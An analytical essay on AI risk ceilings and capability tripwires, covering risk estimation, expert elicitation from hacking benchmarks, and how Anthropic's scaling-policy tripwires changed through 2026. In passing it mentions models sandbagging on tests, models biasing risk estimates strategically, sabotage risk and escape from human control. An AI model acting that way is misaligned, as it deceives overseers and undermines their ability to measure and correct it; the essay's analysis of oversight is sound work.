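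Reporting risk in bands makes false precision harder. In the invented example, the central estimate of 0.00009 falls in the band from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and the 95th percentile falls in the next band up. A regulator who saw both bands would know that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether the model is under the ceiling.

Uncertainty grows quickly when assessors multiply bands. They might separately estimate the chances that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If each band spans a factor of ten, the product can span a factor of a thousand. Developers near the edge of a band would also have a strong reason to argue for the lower one. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the estimate to be at least one full band below the ceiling.

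### No agreed method yet

The EU's code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods to model systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues' workshop review, which drew on 22 experts, reports no consensus on what those methods are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* covers the whole risk management process, from setting criteria to reducing risk. It attributes some problems to a lack of scientific agreement, some to conflicts with established risk management, and others to companies not doing what experts already agree they should.

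The workshop participants increasingly agreed that assessors should use several risk models at once, as weather forecasters do. If models with different assumptions give similar results, regulators can be more confident. If the results differ, the differences help to identify the assumptions that matter.

A treaty would still need a rule for combining different models' estimates, and regulators should choose it before they see the results. For example, estimates from three models might be that an AI system adds 0.00005, 0.00009 and 0.0004 attacks a year. The middle estimate is under a ceiling of 0.0001, but the average, 0.00018, is well over it.

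### Too little data

The most obvious objection to a ceiling is that nobody can check an estimate of something that has never happened. As with the Navy's submarines, a clean record proves little, because fifty years without a certain kind of attack would still be consistent with a rate 600 times the ceiling in the invented example.

More detailed models do not solve this, because they need more data. Ten uncertain figures form 45 pairs that might be related, and the workshop review notes that most current models treat the figures as independent. But an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so treating these abilities as independent can understate the risk, as it does when aircraft backup systems share a flaw.

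Defenders of risk modelling reply that researchers can test the steps of an attack without waiting for a catastrophe. Researchers can compare how well people perform a step with and without AI, and Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such experiments. One of their models predicts that once AI can solve everything in BountyBench, ransomware gangs will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. Security firms should be able to see such an increase, and if it does not happen, the model needs correcting.

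This reply is fairly strong for cybercrime, where attacks are frequent. It is weaker for engineered pandemics, since researchers can test only some of the steps safely, and weaker still for an AI that escapes human control.

### Baselines that move

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and most companies' safety frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available. Jackson and colleagues warn that this baseline can gradually normalise intolerable risk.

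In the invented example, the expected number of successful attacks without AI is 0.001 a year. Suppose each new model is allowed to add 0.0001 to the risk from the models before it. After 20 models that each add the full amount, the total is 0.003, three times the original risk, even though every developer has complied. Once one company has released a dangerous model, a competitor can also use it as an excuse to release an equally dangerous one, arguing that the second model adds no risk.

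The usual remedy is to compare every model with a world without AI. The second model to add 0.0001 would then fail, because it would bring the total addition to 0.0002. This stops the gradual increase, but it can also block a model that adds no further risk, such as an identical copy of a dangerous model that is already free to download.

Attacks carried out without AI are also becoming harder to observe. As attackers start to use AI for routine work, investigators will have few cases without it to study, and the common databases of software flaws typically do not record whether AI helped to find them. The workshop review suggests that experiments with recruited participants may eventually be the only way to measure AI's effect. Governments could record a baseline now and keep using it, but it would slowly become inaccurate as defences and the number of potential attackers changed.

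A treaty could limit both the risk each model adds to a frozen baseline and the total risk from all AI. The limit on the total would rule out an increase that the individual limits allowed. But governments would then have to divide the permitted total among developers, which British nuclear regulators gave up trying to do for reactors.

### Attacks that nobody modelled

An estimate built from scenarios omits any attack the scenarios don't cover. Bayesian networks normally include an allowance for unknown causes, called a leak term, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They also say their method probably underestimates risks with rare but enormous losses, and that it does not produce a figure for total risk. The workshop review concludes that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, whereas regulators who enforce a ceiling need an upper bound.

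A lower bound can still prove that a model breaks the rule. If the attacks that assessors have studied add 0.0005 a year, the model exceeds a ceiling of 0.0001 regardless of what other attacks add. But if the studied attacks add 0.00009, the model complies only if all other attacks together add no more than 0.00001.

Regulators could allow for attacks the scenarios miss by lowering the limit on the estimate. If they thought the scenarios covered half the risk, they could require the estimate to stay below 0.00005. But nobody can measure what share the scenarios cover. A broad search like that of Wisakanto and colleagues should find more of the missing attacks, but it cannot show how many remain, so this objection to a numerical ceiling has a weaker reply than the others.

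### The pressure to estimate low

A developer with billions of dollars at stake has many ways to lower an estimate, and most of them look reasonable. It can define the scenarios narrowly, choose optimistic experts, or put little effort into testing its model. The model might also hide its abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of weak testing or sandbagging to outweigh every other uncertainty, because either one would lower all the estimates at once.

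Suppose tests indicate that a model gives attackers no help, so its developer adds no safeguards. If there is a 10% chance that the tests missed an ability that would add 0.009 attacks a year, the expected addition is 0.0009 attacks a year, nine times the ceiling.

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers produce the estimates, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Auditors can check explicit numbers more easily than phrases such as "significant uplift". In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three.

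That is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and the errors were large enough to notice. Small errors in the same direction would be harder to catch. If an attack required 12 steps to succeed and a developer lowered the probability of each by a fifth, the attack's estimated chance of success would fall by 93%. Auditors therefore need to make some estimates themselves instead of only reviewing the developer's.

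Using AI models as estimators would make this cheaper, but AI systems would then be judging the danger of similar systems. The workshop review warns that more capable models might bias their answers strategically. Outside sources have interests too. Security companies, for example, may exaggerate threats such as phishing to sell their products.

### Standard risk tiers

Each AI company currently defines its own levels of danger. In the frameworks that Jackson and colleagues compared, Amazon's "critical" level includes AI that helps a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. OpenAI's "critical" level includes AI that can find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The same model could therefore be rated critical at one company and not at the other.

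In 2025 Nicholas Caputo and others at Oxford proposed standard risk tiers for the whole industry. Jackson and colleagues quote them as saying that quantitative modelling helps people understand "what risks a system actually poses", not only whether a harmful capability exists.

Standard tiers would give a treaty a common scale. One tier might contain every system that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing more than 1,000 people by between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. Assessors could use scenarios, a Bayesian network or broad bands, as long as they reported the result in the same units, for the same period and against the same baseline. Governments could then compare models from different countries and apply the same duties to all models in a tier. They would also have less reason to argue about exact estimates, except near a boundary, where the difference between 0.00009 and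 0.00011 would change a model's tier.

Shared tiers would not make the estimates more accurate, and governments would still have to decide which tier to forbid. Jackson and colleagues say that defining intolerable risk is a societal question, not a statistical one. They note that people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks have little control over the companies and governments that create the risk, and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. If developers write the tiers, the people who bear the risk may have no say in where the boundaries are.

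## Capability tripwires as stand-ins for probability estimates

Because a model's abilities are easier to test than the risk it poses, many AI developers base their decisions on capability tripwires. They promise to have certain safeguards in place before any model reaches a tripwire. Researchers call such a promise an if-then commitment.

An international limit could work the same way for models it does not prohibit. Regulators would estimate the risk once, when they chose the tripwire, and then only test each new model against it, so they would not have to argue about probabilities before every release. But the tripwire is only as reliable as the original estimate, which goes out of date.

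### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It was an AI model that could replace a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and even fewer would want to use it. A model that advised as well as an expert would make the expertise available to every user.

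The commitment has five parts:

- The threat. Far more people could make weapons of mass destruction.
- The tripwire. The model can advise a malicious person with a college education, but no relevant expertise, well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon.
- The tests. Evaluators check how close each model is to the tripwire.
- The safeguards. Once a model reaches the tripwire, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model file.
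- The duty to stop. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not release the model or even store it.

In practice a developer would have to stop earlier, because it needs to pause development when tests show a model getting close.

The tripwire still contains a probability. Karnofsky suggests that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%, for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months. But this is the chance that one person succeeds with the model's help, so it does not depend on how many people would try, and experiments can partly measure it.

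People who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever exist can accept the same if-then commitment, since the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond testing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly argues that such a commitment settles who must act, and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed.

Karnofsky also suggests that a company's voluntary commitment could include an escape clause allowing it to stop complying if a rival that ignores the rules were close to building a more capable model. Such a clause would be much more damaging in a treaty, because almost any government could point to a rival.

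### Testing for the ability

In the most direct test, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their results with those of a group without the model. Nobody could run this safely, so researchers use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play a future AI and advise novices by text message, which shows where expert help matters most. The cheapest substitute is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

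Quick question-and-answer tests are informative mainly when the model does badly. A model that fails them probably can't guide a novice through months of work, but passing them doesn't show that it can. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. One such test would check whether the model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. If the model passes, no practical test remains to show that it lacks the dangerous ability, so developers should act as if it may well have it.

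Any of these tests can understate a model's abilities if it would do better with more training or tools, or overstate them if it has memorised similar tasks. The Carnegie primer recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

A treaty would also have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers said in 2025 they could not rule out that further tests would show new models had crossed a threshold. A developer has a reason to test well if the duties apply until someone shows that a model lacks the ability, but benefits from weak tests if they apply only after someone proves that the model has it.

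### Choosing what to test for

Karnofsky gives several criteria for a good tripwire. There should be a plausible account of how the ability leads to harm, and the ability should be one that might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards against that harm should be hard to put in place, because developers could adopt easy ones now. Evaluators should be able to design a limit eval from the tripwire's description.

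The potential damage should also be very high. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. These figures take society's response into account. For example, AI could help criminals commit fraud on a large scale, but banks would probably improve their fraud detection after the early cases.

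Six abilities met the criteria, at least provisionally:

- guiding a novice to a basic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to develop far more destructive ones
- raising such a state's hacking ability to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
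- automating or greatly speeding up AI research itself

The first two tripwires easily reach the damage figures, since a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars. The case for the hacking tripwires is weaker. Karnofsky's main example of a damaging cyberattack, NotPetya in 2017, cost an estimated $10 billion, and he accepts that further analysis might show that heavy precautions aren't worth their cost.

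Karnofsky and his collaborators made only rough estimates of the damage, and he presents the list as a way to start a discussion. He also discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

### From a ceiling to a tripwire

Koessler and colleagues propose a more systematic way to choose tripwires:

1. Set a risk ceiling.
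2. Build a risk model that traces the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. At first it may cover only a few important scenarios.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the ceiling unless the developer added safeguards.

That level becomes the tripwire, and developers then decide mainly by capability.

The ceiling keeps the tripwires consistent with each other. Without one, a company might accidentally tolerate far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons, because it would have no common unit for comparing a hacking test with a biology test. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. A tripwire chosen that way can be too strict if attackers cannot obtain the model or society can defend itself.

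Another advantage is that experts can make the estimate before any particular product is waiting for approval, which puts them under less pressure to make it low. Some pressure remains, because companies can still see that a lower estimate means a looser tripwire.

Koessler and colleagues warn that the ceiling should inform the tripwire but not determine it, because the estimates connecting the two are so unreliable. They say companies should also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as several independent layers of protection. A company might even keep a tripwire that seems too loose if the capability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate.

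This flexibility is reasonable for a company experimenting with a new method, but it would be dangerous in a treaty because a government that wanted a looser tripwire could always find reasons to distrust an estimate. The parties could agree that other considerations may make a tripwire stricter than the calculated one, but never looser.

Some tripwires cannot be derived from a risk ceiling. AI that automates AI research could make many different dangers arrive sooner, and there is no single chain of events to model. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their tripwire for this ability on the speed of AI progress. They would measure progress, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. This can work as an alarm, but it doesn't measure how much risk the faster progress brings.

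### One ceiling, two tripwires

The hypothetical terrorism example from the discussion of ceilings can also be calculated in reverse, starting from the ceiling. Terrorists attempt two attacks a year, each with a 0.0005 chance of success without AI. The ceiling allows an AI model to add at most 0.0001 successful attacks a year.

- With two attempts a year, the chance of success per attempt may rise by at most 0.00005 (0.0001 ÷ 2).
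- Without safeguards, the model may therefore raise the chance from 0.0005 to 0.00055 and no further.
- If safeguards remove 99% of the added risk, the permitted rise is 100 times larger, or 0.005. The model may then raise the chance to 0.0055 for someone with full access to it.

The ceiling leads to two tripwires, at 0.00055 and 0.0055. A developer may release a model below the lower tripwire without special precautions. A model between the two needs the safeguards, and above the higher one the safeguards are not enough.

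Now suppose that terrorists start to attempt four attacks a year, with or without AI.

| Attempts per year | Tripwire without safeguards | Tripwire with safeguards that remove 99% of the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00055 | 0.0055 |
| 4 | 0.000525 | 0.003 |

Both permitted rises have halved. A model that raises the chance of success to 0.005 used to be legal with safeguards and is now too dangerous to release, even though the model hasn't changed and would get the same score on every test.

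Evaluators could not measure the lower tripwire directly. A rise from 0.0005 to 0.00055 means one extra success in 20,000 attempts, and an experiment would need more than 3 million volunteers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a rise to 0.0055 would take about 2,000 per group to detect. Evaluators therefore have to measure something easier, such as which hacking puzzles a model can solve, and experts must then translate the results into probabilities.

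### Turning puzzles into probabilities

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a criminal gang has tricked its way into the systems of a large American company and must now create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%.

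The researchers chose five puzzles from the Cybench set. The fastest human team took 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts estimated the gang's chance of success if it used a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. They then discussed and revised their answers, as in the later study of nine cyberattacks. The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes per puzzle.

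The experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the gang's chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed about what the puzzles show. One group thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware involves many messy, connected problems that a neat puzzle does not capture. For the fourth puzzle, which took people about four hours, the final estimates were 55% to 60% in the first group and 33% in the second.

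Because of this disagreement, the two groups would put the tripwire in different places. If a regulator's risk model allowed the gang's chance of success to reach 50%, the more worried group would put the tripwire somewhere between the third and fourth puzzles, while the other group would let a model solve the fourth puzzle without triggering any new duties.

The time people take to solve a puzzle is also an imperfect guide to danger. One expert's estimate fell from 45% for the second puzzle to 40% for the third, even though the third had taken people about three times as long. The expert considered the third puzzle more tedious than creative, and so less relevant to writing malware.

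The study was a small pilot. Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, but the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task. Some participants felt tempted to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and they want tests that resemble the steps of a real attack.

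Even reading a model's score requires assumptions. For their later study of nine cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues had to work out the hardest Cybench puzzle that a leading model could reliably solve. The available score did not cover 5 of the 42 puzzles, so they assumed the model would have failed all five. This assumption makes the model look weaker and lowers the estimated risk, although they call it conservative. A regulator checking a tripwire should assume the model would have solved the missing puzzles.

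### Pairing each tripwire with a safeguard

A test score shows that safeguards are necessary, but not whether the existing ones are strong enough. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a score on hacking tests, tracks the danger. A key control indicator, such as how often users trick the model into breaking its rules each month, tracks how well the safeguards work.

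A risk model connects these two indicators with the ceiling, so any two of the three determine the third. In the invented example with two attempts a year, if an AI model raises the chance of success to 0.001, safeguards must remove 90% of the added risk. They must remove 98.9% if the chance rises to 0.005, and 99.9% if it rises to 0.05.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example that uses real tests. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, its developer must protect it to a published security standard to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They stress that it is still difficult to reliably calculate how test scores and safeguards relate to risk.

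If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it must pause development. This could happen often, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks. Developers may find it easier to limit what a model can do than to invent a better safeguard.

Past a certain level of ability, testing whether a model *can* cause a disaster no longer helps, because everyone knows it can. The developer then needs positive evidence that it won't. When Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025, nobody had demonstrated a method that could give strong assurance of this for large language models. A treaty could replace tripwires with a prohibition at that level until such a method exists.

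### Leaving a margin of safety

A tripwire placed exactly at the calculated limit leaves no room for error. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise governments and companies to place the tripwire earlier, where a model causes a "substantial" increase in risk rather than a "severe" one. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a limit about halfway to the ability of a human expert.

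As with a ceiling, regulators can use a cautious figure instead of the best estimate. Suppose the best estimate is that a model raises the chance of a successful attack to 0.005, but the true figure could be from 0.003 to 0.007. The best estimate is below the tripwire of 0.0055, but the upper end of the range is above it, so the developer would need more evidence or better safeguards.

Raman and colleagues also want to set some tripwires without counting safeguards, because users can often get around them. In the invented example, if someone discovered a trick that reduced the safeguards' effectiveness from 99% to 90%, the model at 0.005 would add 0.0009 attacks a year, nine times the ceiling. But a regulator who ignored safeguards would have to use the tripwire of 0.00055, which nobody can measure and which might catch many useful models. A more workable rule might count only the protection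 that remains after independent experts have tried to break the safeguards.

A tripwire so low that any detectable increase in risk counted as intolerable would also give developers a reason not to look for increases. Raman and colleagues would instead treat a small increase as a signal to test more thoroughly and prepare safeguards.

They would set a lower capability threshold for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, since software companies can often issue a patch faster and more cheaply than governments can build physical defences. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model would cross their proposed threshold if it were "substantially more useful" than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack. A treaty would have to define "substantially" by specifying the experiment and the result that triggers the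 duties.

### What experts thought of the idea

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how much they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part, though many skipped some questions.

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
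| Capability thresholds should show when extra safeguards are needed | 1.21 |
| Threat models should inform capability thresholds | 1.05 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported tripwires more firmly than the method of deriving them from ceilings. Those in the private sector were neutral about that method, averaging −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. Schuett and colleagues link the lack of enthusiasm for strict decisions to the unreliability of risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues would not let a ceiling determine the tripwire for the same reason.

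The experts supported a mixed system of capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and red lines (1.01). The survey defined red lines as abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The experts supported a company pausing development more strongly over a red line (1.27) than over a capability threshold for which it lacked adequate safeguards (0.83).

The survey is weak evidence that thresholds are a good idea. Jonas Schuett and colleagues did not ask this directly, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the paper that proposed deriving tripwires from ceilings.

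### What a tripwire leaves out

A capability test measures what a model can do, but the risk also depends on the people who misuse it and the society they attack. Jackson and colleagues point out that the governments that met in Seoul in 2024 listed safeguards, foreseeable misuse and a model's reach among the things to consider.

A model can increase risk by prompting more attacks, even if it makes no attacker more competent. Suppose a new model leaves the chance of success at 0.0005 per attempt, but terrorists believe it will help them and attempt four attacks a year instead of two. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.002 a year. The increase is ten times the ceiling, and no test of the model's abilities would reveal it.

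Who has access to a model matters just as much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that capability thresholds specify what developers should do as models improve, but specify little about who may obtain the dangerous ability. The experts in the malware study estimated the gang's chances assuming it already had full use of the model. Anterola and colleagues adjust their harm estimates for access. They note that a model can do more harm if people can download it rather than only use it online, because they can then copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

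Better defences reduce the risk from a given model. Karnofsky notes that strict controls on materials and on DNA synthesis might stop people from making biological weapons even with expert advice. Suppose, in the invented example with two attempts a year, that new controls halve the chance of success both with and without AI. The model at 0.005 would then need safeguards that remove about 98% of the added risk, instead of 98.9%. A fixed tripwire would not account for governments' improved defences.

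Testing models one at a time can also miss what they do together, because each might be below the tripwire on its own. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of freely available models outperformed single specialised ones on various tasks.

### When to recalculate

A tripwire should change when the facts behind it change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures. If leading models solved every task in a test, regulators would need a different measure, because the test could no longer show which models were more dangerous.

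The risk should be recalculated immediately after changes such as a sharp rise in attempted attacks, a new way to get past common safeguards, or the public release of a previously secret model file. Campos and colleagues suggest that developers monitor changes outside the company, such as criminals' growing use of AI. Intelligence agencies may know more than developers about how many groups are planning attacks, so governments would have to supply some of the figures.

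Better prompts and tools can gradually make a model more capable after its release, so a model that was safely below the tripwire could later cross it without any further training. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their tests at fixed intervals as well as when they use more computing power.

Governments may find it hard to agree on a new figure. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that disputes about where a threshold lies or whether someone has crossed it can block joint action, as they have in climate negotiations. A state whose companies were close to the tripwire would have a strong reason to delay a stricter one. The treaty could give each tripwire an expiry date, after which a stricter default would apply until the parties agreed on a replacement.

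## How capability tripwires have worked in practice

AI companies have used capability tripwires since September 2023, when Anthropic published a policy based on them. The companies adopted them voluntarily, so their experience is an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. But it shows what developers do when a model reaches a tripwire, or when they can no longer rule out that it has. Anthropic's decisions are the easiest to follow because it publishes each version of its policy with a log of the changes.

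### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below those thresholds. If no safeguards could keep the risk below them, the company would "not develop or deploy" the model at all.

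On paper this resembles the lower tier of a hybrid limit, with a test of residual risk and a duty to stop, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. A company may base a threshold on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and it may change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

At the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These thresholds could have given the companies a common definition of intolerable risk.

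The UK government announced at the time that the companies would publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. At least four signatories had therefore still not published a framework about ten months after the deadline, even though publishing a document is much easier than stopping work on a model.

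### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
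|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The criteria on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, matter most for a numerical ceiling. The assessors wanted companies to state this tolerance as a probability and a severity, but every company scored below 25% on these criteria. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so a regulator could not check residual risk against them.

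The promises to stop were also weak. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not specify who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which allows standards to fall across the industry.

The scores depend on the assessors' view of good risk management. They took their benchmark from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos worked on both papers. A company with a sound but different approach could therefore score badly. The assessors scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

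### Anthropic's biological tripwire

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a tripwire for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed the tripwire if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic then had to apply safeguards called ASL-3, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model file from thieves not working for a state.

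The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the tripwire unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests alone did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

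The best evidence that tripwires can work comes from Anthropic, which added costly safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. It reports that having to comply with its own policy pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies have since built similar filters for dangerous biological content.

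But in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considers this the most serious disclosure in the company's risk report that month. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the same document, points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier.

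Contractors are probably easier to trace than anonymous users, so the added danger may have been small. But a required safeguard still failed for eleven months, and no test of the model's abilities could have revealed the failure.

### A tripwire for automated research

Anthropic had more trouble with its tripwires for AI that automates AI research. In version 2.2, a model crossed the lower of the two if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own.

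On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this tripwire, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the tripwire, and it has revised the new one twice since.

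| Version | A model crosses the tripwire if |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | it could double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, as opposed to researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

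The latest change excludes a case that the earlier wording left open. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its former pace, but AI tools double it again. The overall pace is unchanged, so the second condition is not met, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools. Anthropic argues that the two effects might continue to cancel out, and that the tripwire is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a reasonable aim, but to check this condition, evaluators now have to judge what is driving the whole trend as well as test the model. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

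METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment using extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Tripwires were meant to save regulators from having to argue about risk before every release. In this case, the company and its reviewer agreed about the risk but were less sure about the tripwire.

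Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The tests are also becoming less useful. By August, Anthropic's models were scoring near the top of its best task-based tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

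Anthropic also rewrote its higher biological tripwire in May 2026. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace rare specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, which makes the tripwire harder to cross. But the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19, which makes it easier to cross.

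In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that the model did not reach this tripwire, "with some uncertainty". The company kept the same biological safeguards on Fable, the version for general use. Its summary does not say whether the model would have crossed the old tripwire.

### What version 3 changed in the promise to stop

In its first policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Version 2.2 set out the steps in more detail:

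1. If Anthropic could not apply the ASL-3 safeguards at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance.
2. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the model file if the problem was security.
3. It would not train models of equal or greater ability until it met the security standard.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a tripwire, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

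Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but now commits to delaying development in only two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research tripwire.

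| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Stop if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Might lower its requirements | No commitment to delay |

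A close race against a careless competitor is probably the most dangerous of these situations, and Anthropic has not firmly promised to stop in that case. Since version 3.1, its policy has made clear that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4, still current in early December 2026, says Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

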